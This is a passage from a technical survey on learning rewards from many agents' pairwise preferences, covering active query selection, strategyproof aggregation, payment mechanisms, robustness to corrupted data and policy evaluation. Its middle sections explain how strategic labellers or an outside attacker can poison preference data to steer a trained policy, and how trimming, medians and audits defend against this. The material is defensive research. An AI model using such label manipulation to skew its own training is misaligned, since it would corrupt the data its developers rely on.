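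*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a criterion that distinguishes between the two comparisons. It chooses the query whose label has the highest mutual information with the reward model's parameters, which is the query expected to reduce uncertainty about them most. The mutual information is zero for the first comparison and about 0.044 bits for company 1's label on the second. Because this is a small amount, the developer needs to repeat the second comparison.

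Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, draw two plausible models of the rewards and transitions, compute the best policy for each, and have a rater compare one trajectory from each policy. This suits their aim of finding the best policy rather than estimating the whole reward function, because for a single learner the comparison tests the two leading candidates against each other. A developer could adapt the method to games by computing an equilibrium for each model, but it would fail completely in the delivery example. The two equilibria there are "both morning" and "both evening", so the rater would keep comparing those two outcomes, which is the one comparison that cannot distinguish the games.

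Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, ask about deviations instead. Their method begins with 50 random comparisons for each agent and fits a function that predicts that agent's choices. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the learned game, with an extra term that pushes the agents towards decisions they have not tried.
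2. For each agent, hold the others' decisions fixed and compute its best response in the learned game, with a little random noise added.
3. Ask the agent whether it prefers its current decision or the noisy best response.
4. Refit the functions, and reduce the extra term and the noise over time.

In simulated control problems with three or four agents, the agents' costs after 200 rounds differed from those at a true equilibrium by between 0.1% and 1.2% of the range of equilibrium costs. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and the simulated agents never made mistakes. In the control problems, they also preferred whichever decision was closer to their true best response, so their answers may be more informative than a real agent's would be.

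Comparisons of this kind provide less information about equilibria in which agents randomize. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) shows that games with identical preference data can differ in the quantities that standard learning methods use, because error-free labels do not show the size of a preference. For example, if each vehicle's loss from a crash at the junction in the previous section is 20 instead of 10, its preference between going and waiting stays the same, whatever the other vehicle does. But in the equilibrium where both vehicles go with the same probability, that probability falls from 4/15 to 4/25. Error-free comparisons can show whether a fixed joint action is an equilibrium. To find randomized equilibria or measure a Nash gap, the developer has to estimate the sizes of the preferences from noisy labels.

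For label vectors over whole trajectories, a developer could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Fit several reward models for each player that explain the existing labels about equally well.
2. Compute a candidate joint policy from their average.
3. For each player, hold the other players at the candidate policy and find the deviation that gains the most under any of the models.
4. Take the player with the largest possible gain. Run the candidate and that player's deviation from the same starting state, in a simulator if the deviation could be dangerous, and have all the agents compare the two trajectories.
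5. Add the label vector to the data, refit the models, and repeat until no model gives any player more than a small gain.

This procedure is a sketch, and I know of no test of it as a whole. At the loading bay, we might start with mutual cooperation as the candidate and ask the companies to compare it with company 1 blocking the bay alone. With about 80 comparisons, we could estimate company 1's gain of 1 with a standard error of 0.25, which is enough to reject the candidate. The next candidate would be mutual defection, and testing one deviation by each company would take another 160 comparisons.

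Estimating a player's gain from deviating requires only that player's label, but the full vector of labels is worth collecting. Company 1's labels for its own deviations don't link mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they can't show which of the two it prefers. If company 1 also labels the pairs in which company 2 deviates, the developer can add up the differences. Company 1's return rises by 1 when it switches from mutual cooperation to blocking alone, then falls by 3 when company 2 also blocks. The developer can infer that company 1's return is 2 lower under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation, without comparing the two directly.

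Refitting after every vector would be slow. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects a batch of trajectory pairs, then picks the ones that most increase the determinant of a coverage matrix like Σʳ, so that several people can label them at once. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also considers how diverse the trajectories are, which helps avoid a batch of near-duplicates. The determinant rule alone would move towards uniform coverage and use labels on joint actions far from any equilibrium. To avoid this, a developer could restrict the batch to deviations from the current candidate.

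*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels needed, and the bound adapts to each problem's difficulty, but careful selection does not always help in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an uncertainty-based method with random selection for training language models, using the same number of labels, and found random selection hard to beat. Random pairs may work less well in games, because agents following a well-coordinated joint policy rarely deviate alone by chance. They are still a useful safeguard, since several reward models can agree and all be wrong about a deviation absent from the data. The developer should therefore use some of the labels on random deviations and check whether any of them gain more than the models predicted.

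## Guarding against strategic and corrupted labels

Wrong labels have so far been honest mistakes, but an agent that knows how the developer will use its labels may do better by misreporting. In the running example, the utilitarian rule chooses C, agent 1's least favourite. The other two agents' returns add up to 4 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, so A wins if agent 1 appears to value it more than 3 units above B and more than 6 units above C. The true gaps are 1 and 3. To make A win, agent 1 has to label A as better than B more than 95.3% of the time instead of the honest 73.1%, and A as better than C more than 99.8% of the time instead of the honest 95.3%. Its return then rises from 1 to 4, while agent 3's falls from 9 to 0 and the total falls from 11 to 8.

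Agent 1 only has to choose its true favourite more consistently, without claiming any preference it doesn't have. An honest agent that took more care would do the same. For this reason, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define misreporting by the reward function behind the labels. Both honest and strategic agents label according to the Bradley-Terry model, but a strategic agent uses false rewards in place of its true ones. Counting changes to individual labels would not distinguish manipulation from an agent correcting its own mistakes. A training method is strategyproof if no agent can raise its own expected return by using false rewards, whatever labels the others give.

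Limiting how strong an agent's preferences can appear changes which lie works best but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the developer rescales every agent's returns to run from 0 to 1. With honest labels, A wins with a total of 2, against 1.78 for B, and agent 3 gets nothing. Agent 3 can now gain by understating its preference for C over B. If it labels C as better than B less than 88.1% of the time, instead of the honest 99.3%, B's rescaled return for agent 3 rises above two thirds. B then wins, and agent 3 gets a return of 4 on the original scale.

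Pooling the labels doesn't help either. The pooled fit ranks trajectories by their total wins and also chooses A, but only narrowly. Agent 3 can make B win by labelling B as better than C about 10% of the time instead of 0.7%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out this incentive in methods that follow the Borda count.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

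Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem concerns a rule that takes one ranking from each voter and returns a single winner. Suppose that:

- the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings;
- at least three different options can win;
- no voter can ever get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

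There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Restricting the possible rankings can also help. The agents in the running example have single-peaked preferences along the line A, B, C, so the developer could ask each for its favourite and choose the median. The favourites are A, A and C, so the median is A, and agent 3 can't change it by naming B instead. The agents have no reason to lie, but agent 3 still gets nothing from this outcome.

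Lotteries can also guard against strategic labels, but only in limited forms. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Gibbard's later theorem on randomised rules allows only mixtures of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options. For example, the developer could pick an agent at random and do what that agent likes best. In the running example, this gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, for an average total of 9.

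The theorem also doesn't show how often a voter can gain from lying, or whether the voter knows enough about the others to try. Agent 1, for example, had to know that the other two returns added up to 4, 7 and 10. The theorem matters little for specialists who all want the right answer and gain nothing from a wrong one.

### What truthful reporting costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that agents can manipulate two methods from the section on welfare functions, the cautious utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues and *MaxMin-RLHF*. In an example adapted from theirs, two residents judge a robot by its speed and quietness. Option a scores ½ on both, and option b scores ¾ for speed and 0 for quietness. Resident 1 cares only about speed and resident 2 only about quietness, so the totals are 1 for a and ¾ for b. If resident 1 pretends to dislike quietness as much as it likes speed, its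 score for a falls to 0, and b wins by ¾ to ½.

The same lie succeeds under the egalitarian rule if resident 2 gives both features a weight of ½. With honest labels, the worse-off resident gets ½ from a and ⅜ from b, so the rule chooses a. After the lie, a appears to leave resident 1 with nothing, so the rule chooses b.

Both methods keep a separate reward model for each agent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests this as one defence, along with more informative labels and rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count. The two examples show that separate models are not enough on their own.

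A single strategic agent can also destroy nearly all the welfare. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, everyone except agent 1 gets a high return from a and nothing from b. Agent 1 gets a tiny return from b, which also scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. Agent 1 gets b chosen by labelling as if it cared strongly about that feature. Its influence is limited only by the largest weight the reward model allows.

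Making a method strategyproof has a price too. Suppose three agents have these returns:

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 |

A dictator would choose its own favourite over S and lose about two thirds of the possible welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use cases like this to prove that, with k agents, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best total welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. They turn each voting problem into a reward-learning problem with the same rankings, so a better strategyproof method would give a voting rule that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out. To cover randomised policies, they add many possible shared second choices, so that a rule limited to two fixed options will nearly always miss the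 right one.

This is a worst case. In the running example, a dictatorship of agent 1 achieves 8 of a possible 11, and a dictatorship of agent 3 achieves all 11.

### A median rule

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume linear rewards and policies that can set the average value of each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates it starts from:

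1. Fit each agent's weights to that agent's labels alone.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights from these sets, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Choose the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these medians.

With unlimited data, the policy sets each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so agents gain nothing by exaggerating. Suppose agent 1 wants a quieter robot. If the median weight on quietness is positive, the robot is already as quiet as possible. If the median is negative, most agents want the opposite, and a larger positive weight from agent 1 leaves the median negative. The agents are in effect holding a majority vote between two options on each feature, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to such votes. With an odd number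 of agents, the outcome depends only on the signs of their weights, so the developer also doesn't have to choose the units discussed in the section on welfare functions.

With finite data, estimation errors can change the sign of a small weight, so lying may pay a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound agent i's gain, up to a constant, by

κᵢ √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from each agent, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving it takes four times as many labels. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly agent i's comparisons cover the policy they cover worst. Pessimistic methods usually need data only on the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy, so here the comparisons must cover all of them.

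The loss of average welfare, again up to constants, is at most

√( d log(k/δ) / k ) + k C √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ),

where C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term shrinks as labels accumulate. The first comes from using the median in place of the average and shrinks only as the number of agents grows, so the theorem promises little to three residents. The bound holds whether the agents label honestly or follow any other strategy that is never worse for them.

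The first term also depends on an unstated assumption. The proof relies on the claim that the median and average of many agents' weights converge for any distribution without heavy tails, which is false for skewed distributions. Suppose 60% of agents give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 2, and the feature can range from −1 to 1. The median is −1, so the algorithm sets the feature to −1, and the average return is −0.2. Setting it to 1 would give 0.2. Adding more agents does not close this gap. The guarantee therefore holds only for populations in which the median and average agree, and it fails where a minority cares more than the majority does, as agent 3 does about C.

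The requirement that features be independent is also strong. If the robot can move faster only by making more noise, the developer can't set speed and noise separately, and the strategyproofness guarantee no longer applies. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to whole trajectories, where the average features must meet the same requirement, but they support this extension with proofs, not experiments.

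*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports a related result for ordinary pooled training. If agents can misreport which option they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, training approaches "voting by issues", a strategyproof rule that decides each issue separately. The result presumably depends on separable issues, because error-free rankings of whole trajectories lead to the Borda count, which is not strategyproof.

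### Charging agents for their influence

Money offers a way to keep the utilitarian rule and still make honesty pay. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. The developer finds the others' highest possible total without the agent and subtracts their total under the chosen policy. If one unit of return is worth one unit of money to everyone, the payments in the running example are:

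| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from C | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Others' best total without this agent | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Others' total under C | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Return minus payment | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If agent 1 lies to get A, the others' total drops from 10 to 4 and agent 1 pays 6, so it ends up with −2 instead of 1. Agent 3 has no reason to lie either, because getting B would reduce its payment to 2 but leave it with 2 after paying.

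*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this mechanism to groups who share the cost of training one language model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, and the payments account for that penalty.

They first show that when the service is free, a group always gains by under-reporting its reward for its least favourite answer, provided it is not indifferent between answers and gives that answer some positive reward. With the payments, each group does best by reporting both its rewards and its size honestly, and no honest group pays more than its reward from the model. For the common penalties they study, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy differs from this one only by an amount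 that does not depend on the group's own report.

Noise weakens the guarantee only gradually. If the reward model used in training differs from the reported one by at most e on any answer, a group with w members can gain at most 2we by misreporting its rewards. A group may decide that a small gain is not worth working out the best lie.

Computing the payments for n groups takes n extra training runs, because the provider has to find out which model it would have trained without each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can choose among models saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop each extra run early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative payments.

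Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism on a 7-billion-parameter model with two simulated groups. In one task, the groups valued harmlessness and humour, and in the other, they valued faithful summaries and good summaries. One group tried overstating its size and exaggerating its differences from the other. Both strategies produced a model that the group valued more, but its payments rose by more than the gain, so honesty was best in every case. The test covered only these two strategies and a limited set of blended models. It checks the theory but provides little evidence of how people would behave.

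Payments suit delivery companies better than residents. The developer has to know what a unit of return is worth in money, and this may differ between rich and poor agents. In the example, agent 3 pays 6 to avoid being left with nothing, but the money goes to the developer rather than to agents 1 and 2, who put up with C. The method also works only for rules that add up the agents' values. Sun and colleagues note that it does not apply to Nash welfare or the *MaxMin-RLHF* objective.

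Other schemes reward agents with influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that collects labels over time, looks for the most accurate agent and adjusts the agents' weights to encourage honesty. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows unpaid users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. Both approaches assume that some labels are better than others, so they suit the specialists, but a resident who honestly reported preferring the "worse" behaviour would lose influence.

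*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that for any payment scheme there are prompts under which a language model does better by misreporting. The usual guarantee against misreporting assumes that each agent has one fixed set of values. If rewording a prompt changes an automated judge's preferences, it is unclear which of them an honest report should contain. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar doubt about people, who interpret identical questions differently.

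### When the agents also act

Players can use false labels to change which equilibrium the developer computes. In the junction example from the section on joint policies, each company wants its vehicle to go first but would rather have it wait than crash. Suppose company 1 labels as if it would rather crash than wait. The developer concludes that vehicle 1 will go whatever vehicle 2 does, so the only equilibrium has vehicle 2 waiting. If company 2 also labels this way, both vehicles go in the computed equilibrium, and they crash.

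The Nash gap doesn't detect misreported labels, because it is zero for the game as reported. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, since it concerns one policy that the developer installs. A simple defence is to make the contested decision independent of the labels, for example by having the vehicles take turns.

### Tampering with the data

An outsider who alters the file can change any record, not just one agent's labels. Nika and colleagues study the worst case, in which an attacker inspects all m comparisons and rewrites up to a fraction ε < 1/2 of them. The attacker can replace the trajectories as well as the labels. Earlier work had covered such attacks for a single learner, and they extend it to Markov games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

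A little tampering can greatly distort the estimate when an agent has a strong preference. Agent 3 prefers A to C only about once in 8,100 comparisons. If somebody changed its entry in 24 out of 10,000 such comparisons, the estimated gap would fall from 9 to about 6, and A's total would appear as high as C's. The sigmoid is almost flat where one answer is nearly certain, so a tiny change in the frequency causes a large change in the estimated gap.

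The method of Nika and colleagues has three stages:

1. Estimate each agent's reward function with a trimmed likelihood. The program sets aside the labels that fit worst, up to the fraction that may be corrupted, and fits the rest.
2. Estimate the value of each joint policy, and of each player's best deviation from it, by working backwards from the last step. A robust form of regression limits the influence of altered transitions.
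3. Choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap.

The first two stages use separate halves of the data. The third stage uses Zhang and colleagues' cautious search, with estimates that can tolerate corruption.

Trimming can distort the fit when the data are clean. Agent 3 prefers A to B in 1.8% of comparisons, and these exceptions show that its gap is 4 and not larger. If the developer allows for 2% corruption and compares only A with B, trimming can remove every exception, and the fitted gap then grows until it reaches the model's limit. Because the developer doesn't know the true corruption rate, they may set ε too low, which voids the guarantee, or too high, which discards honest labels.

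### How much corruption the method tolerates

The first theorem assumes uniform coverage. Let ξ_R and ξ_P measure coverage of rewards and transitions, with larger values better, and let γ be the noise in the rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap is at most a constant times

Hn [ exp(H + √log(n/2δε)) / ξ_R + (H√d + γ) / ξ_P ] ε + Hn (H√d + γ) √(poly(d) / m) / ξ_P,

where n is the number of players, H is the number of steps and poly(d) is some power of the number of features. The last term shrinks as honest data accumulate. The first remains, because the attacker can corrupt the same fraction of a larger file. Apart from the slowly growing square root inside the exponential, it is proportional to ε. Nika and colleagues describe this as the best possible dependence, based on earlier results for one learner and for two-player zero-sum games.

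The factor exp(H) is a serious weakness because it grows from about 22,000 for 10 steps to about 485 million for 20. It probably has the same cause as agent 3's fragile estimate, since longer episodes allow larger returns and push the labels into the flat part of the sigmoid. The paper's summary table omits this factor, which makes the result look much better for long episodes than it is. The theorem also requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², so a developer who assumes a corruption rate of 0.1% needs 100 times as many comparisons as one who assumes 1%.

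Under unilateral coverage, the data may leave some rewards almost undetermined, so the first stage isn't guaranteed to estimate every weight accurately. Nika and colleagues therefore keep all reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the trimmed fit, and look for the one that makes the Nash gap largest, so that the final policy is safe against a bad case. Because they don't know the true equilibrium or the gradient of the gap there, they replace that gradient with a corruption-resistant estimate of the average difference in features between the two policies that generated the trajectories.

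The substitute is crude because it is the same for every agent and at every step of the search. If one policy generated both trajectories in each pair, the average difference is zero, and the search hardly moves from its random starting point. The proof allows for a biased gradient, but an experiment would be useful to check whether this stage helps.

The resulting bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

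(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) × ( H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) √ε + H² n √(poly(d) / m) ),

where C_R and C_P measure unilateral coverage of rewards and transitions, again with larger values better, and T₁ is the number of search steps. The error now grows with the square root of ε, so halving it means reducing the corruption to a quarter. Nobody has settled whether a better rate is possible under this weaker condition.

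| Target and coverage | Growth with corruption | Growth with episode length | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, uniform | Nearly ε | Exponential | Intractable search |
| Nash, unilateral | √ε | H^(5/2) | Intractable search |
| Coarse correlated, unilateral | √ε | H^(5/2) | Quasi-polynomial |

For long episodes, the square-root bound can be better. With 20 steps and 100 features, each player's return in this model can vary by at most 400. If we set the unknown constants, coverage factors and logarithmic terms to 1, the first theorem's corruption term per player falls below 400 only when fewer than about one comparison in 24 million is corrupt. For the second theorem, the figure is one in 20,000. These figures are not practical thresholds, but they suggest that the guarantees are of little use for a file with 1% corruption.

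The third algorithm replaces the search over joint policies with the simulated play described in the section on joint policies. Its running time includes the term (nd)^log(1/ε), which is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power but more slowly than an exponential. With three players, 100 features and natural logarithms, this term is about 3 × 10¹¹ for ε = 1% and 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.1%, so assuming less corruption makes the algorithm slower. Nika and colleagues leave implementation and experiments to future work, so nobody has shown that any of the three algorithms works on actual label vectors.

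### One dishonest agent

The fraction ε counts whole comparisons, so a comparison with one false entry counts the same as one in which the attacker has replaced both trajectories and every label. The table shows the difference this makes with three agents.

| What happens | False entries | Corrupted comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker reverses every label in 5% of the records | 5% | 5% |
| Each agent's labels are false 5% of the time, independently | 5% | 14% |
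| One agent reverses all of its labels | 33% | 100% |

The theorems don't cover the last case because they require ε to be below one half. The problem gets worse with more agents. With 100 agents, one of them can corrupt every comparison by falsifying 1% of the entries. If seven agents each give false labels 10% of the time, 52% of comparisons contain a false entry.

An agent that exaggerates its preferences changes fewer labels. If the three pairs are equally common, agent 1 can make A win under the utilitarian rule by changing about 11% of its labels. That is within the limit on ε, but trimming makes the exaggeration larger. The false labels all favour trajectories that agent 1 really prefers, so they fit well. Trimming instead removes the labels that fit badly, which are the remaining honest ones that favour the trajectory agent 1 likes less.

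Giving each agent its own corruption rate would be more natural. The first stage already fits each agent's rewards to that agent's entries, so if agent 1 lies and the trajectories are genuine, the estimates for agents 2 and 3 are unaffected. A version of the theorem with separate rates could then guarantee that agents 2 and 3 gain little by deviating, provided that the data cover the equilibrium of the reported game and the deviations from it. Nika and colleagues do not prove such a version. It could guarantee nothing about agent 1, because labels that consistently follow a false reward function are indistinguishable from honest labels from an agent with different preferences. It also would not protect the honest agents from a bad equilibrium, as the junction example shows.

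The developer therefore needs different defences against tampering and lying. To detect tampering, each agent can keep a signed copy of its own answers and of the recordings it saw. If the developer checks 300 randomly chosen comparisons against these copies and they all match, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the file has changed. This check can't detect an agent that lied from the start, because that agent's copy will match the file. Against lying, the developer needs a rule that limits what a lie can achieve, such as the median or a payment, and has to accept the rule's loss of welfare or its cost.

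## Checking the learned policy against each agent's preferences

Even honest labels can lead to a policy that treats one agent badly. To check for this, the developer needs label vectors that were not used in training. If the same trajectory appears in many pairs, holding out random vectors is not enough, because a flexible reward model can memorise the trajectory's score. It is safer to hold out whole trajectories and test only on pairs of them.

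### Testing each agent's rewards

The usual test of a reward model is the share of held-out labels it predicts correctly, but a good average can hide almost complete failure on one agent. Suppose nine agents have agent 1's returns and a tenth has agent 3's. A pooled reward that ranks A, B, C correctly predicts 85% of the labels from each of the nine and less than 1% of the tenth agent's, so its average accuracy is 77%.

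When each agent has a separate model, each model's score has to be judged by a different standard. Predictions based on the true returns would match 85% of agent 1's labels and 99% of agent 3's, because agent 1 contradicts itself more often. A score of 85% is therefore perfect for agent 1 but poor for agent 3. Repeated labels from the same agent give a rough estimate of the highest score possible for that agent.

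Accuracy also doesn't measure the strength of preferences. If a model shrank all of agent 3's returns to a tenth, it would predict the same winner in every pair, but the utilitarian rule would choose A instead of C. The developer should therefore compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. In this example, the model predicts that agent 3 prefers A to C 29% of the time, when the true rate is about 1 in 8,100.

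If the assumption about noise is wrong, the estimated gaps do not add up. When 10% of answers are random, as in the first section, agent 3's labels imply gaps of 2.6 between A and B and 2.8 between B and C, but a gap of only 2.9 between A and C instead of 5.4.

### Testing the policy

A reward model that does well on held-out pairs can still produce a poor policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), notes that a policy may lack the desirable properties of the reward model used to train it. One reason is that training changes which behaviour occurs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the optimised policy may favour behaviour that was rare or absent in the comparisons, and the reward model's errors on such behaviour are unknown.

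The developer should run the trained policy and a reference policy, such as the one in use before training, and have every agent compare the resulting trajectories. Scoring those trajectories with the learned rewards would not replace this comparison, because training has already exploited any errors in the rewards.

The table shows the results such a test would give in the running example if the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often. The last two columns use changes in return relative to the reference policy, so the agents' zero points cancel.

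| New policy | Win rate, agents 1 and 2 | Win rate, agent 3 | Average win rate | Sum of changes | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 17% | 54% | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| B | 55% | 50% | 53% | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 22% | 83% | 43% | +1.3 | −1.7 |

A has the highest average win rate, C has the largest total gain, and B has the smallest loss for any agent. Publishing only the average win rate would make A look like an improvement, although it lowers the agents' total return.

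With many agents, the lowest measured win rate also needs to be rechecked, because it can be low by chance. If 100 agents each make 100 comparisons and every true win rate is 55%, the lowest measured rate will be about 42%. New comparisons from the agent with the lowest rate will show whether its true rate is low.

### Training a deviation for each player

Win rates do not show whether the delivery companies would keep to a joint policy. The Nash gap does, but computing it requires every player's best deviation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) computes this exactly when the game's transitions and rewards are known. In larger or unknown games, the developer can estimate it by training:

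1. Freeze every policy except player i's, and train a new policy for player i to maximise its own return.
2. Repeat this with several algorithms and random starting points, and keep the most profitable deviation.
3. Measure that deviation's gain on fresh episodes, counting a loss as zero.
4. Do the same for the other players, and add up the gains.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on the Nash gap, because the gap uses the best of all possible deviations and training may miss it. When both companies cooperate at the loading bay, the true gap is 2. If training finds that company 1 can gain by blocking the bay but misses the same deviation for company 2, the estimate is 1. That is enough to reject the joint policy, but an estimate of zero may only mean that the search was weak. Running the same search on a joint policy with a known profitable deviation can test this.

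*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used search and reinforcement learning to train best responses. Its estimates of exploitability converged to the exact values in small games, and in large games the method found ways to exploit an agent trained with the AlphaZero algorithm.

The quality of the search for weaknesses can also affect comparisons between policies. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that a learned opponent won about 1.0 units per round of Liar's Poker against an early version of the program Solly, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, although its later weaknesses may have been too subtle for the small network that searched for them. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), two training methods produced agents that were less exploitable than an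 imitation-trained agent in one set of tests, but the difference was less clear with the strongest exploiters found.

*ApproxED* (2023) trains best responses and the joint policy at the same time, so that the policy learns to resist deviations. The final test should still use newly trained deviations, since the policy has already adapted to those it was trained against.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the rewards are right. An error in company 1's learned reward could make a useless deviation look profitable. The developer can check by asking company 1 to compare recordings of the deviation with recordings of the original joint policy.

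### Finding the cause of a bad result

A bad policy can come from wrong rewards, failed optimisation or an aggregation rule that nobody would endorse. Each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewards | An agent's learned reward favours the new policy, but its fresh labels do not | Collect more labels or change the noise model |
| Failed optimisation | Another policy scores higher on the same learned objective | Train longer or change the algorithm |
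| Bad aggregation rule | The rewards predict fresh labels well and no higher-scoring policy turns up, but the agents reject the result | Change the rule |

Suppose the developer wanted to maximise total return and the robot does A. If the learned returns give A a higher total than C, the learned rewards are wrong. If the learned returns match the true ones, C's total is 11 and A's is 8, so the optimisation failed. If the developer instead trained on the pooled reward, A is the best policy by that measure, so more training will not help.

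The optimisation test is one-sided, like the search for deviations. Old checkpoints, the reference policy and runs with different random starts are easy to check for a higher score, but not finding one does not prove that the policy is optimal.

The clearest evidence against the rule is an available policy that every agent prefers to the learned one. For example, all three residents preferred trajectory D to the von Neumann winner's lottery. One agent's objection is not enough to reject the rule, because almost any rule will disappoint somebody.

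### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion measures how much average return a method can lose by choosing a policy without knowing the agents' returns. For a given set of returns, the loss is expressed as a ratio: the highest average return any policy could achieve divided by the average return of the chosen policy. In the running example, this ratio is 11/8 = 1.375 for A, 1.1 for B and 1 for C. A method's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce for any returns the agents might have.

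Even error-free labels don't limit this ratio. Agents with the same rankings as in the running example could get returns of 0.01, 0.01 and 0 from A, and 0, 0 and 1 from C. A would then give one fiftieth of the welfare of C, and this fraction would be even smaller if the first two agents got less from A.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that noisy labels do better. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users follow the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in utility multiplied by the same β for everyone. A larger β means less noise. The number of users is unlimited, but each may supply only one comparison, and nothing links the labels to particular people. The results use the quantity

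D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay close to a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (standard RLHF) or DPO | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Lower limit for any method with one comparison per user | D | D |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the labels without fitting a separate reward model. In this analysis, it produces the same policy as training on a pooled reward.

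If a user comparing the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 1/D, or 43%, of the best achievable average utility. When any policy is allowed, the guarantee for a pooled reward is weaker, at 1/D², or about 18%, since D² is 5.5.

Actual losses can be much smaller. Dividing the running example's returns by 9 puts them in the required range, with β = 9 and D = 4.5, yet the von Neumann winner, B, has a ratio of only 1.1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) computed exact distortion for a family of voting rules. With few alternatives, the exact values were much better than the general bounds, and different rules came out best.

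### Why some loss is unavoidable

The limit D arises because the sigmoid flattens, which hides strong preferences. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every comparison then splits fifty-fifty, so no method can identify the answer the minority values from single anonymous labels. But that answer's average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, which gives the ratio of 2.34.

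A developer with label vectors can do better, because enough repeated labels from each agent reveal that agent's preferences up to a constant. A few repeats may not be enough. For any fixed number of repeats, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that produce the same labels but have opposite average preferences.

For example, suppose 90% of agents prefer x to y with probability 0.55 and 10% do so with probability 0.05. On average, these agents have a higher return from y. Swapping x and y gives a second population with a higher average return from x. With one or two labels per agent, both populations produce the same distribution of labels. With three, the share of agents who choose x every time is 15.0% in the first population and 16.8% in the second.

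### The dispute over pooled rewards

The exponential loss for pooled rewards occurs when the comparisons concentrate on behaviour that the policy will rarely produce. Suppose users value three answers as follows, again with β = 4.6.

| Share of users | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

If Z is 100 times as common in the comparisons as X or Y, the rewards of X and Y depend mostly on how they do against Z. Y beats Z in 4.9% of comparisons and X beats Z in 4.4%, so Y gets the higher reward. If the trained policy has to stay close to a reference policy that almost never produces Z, training favours Y over X, although X has nearly five times the average utility and 69% of users prefer X in a direct comparison. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares only policies that are close enough to the reference.

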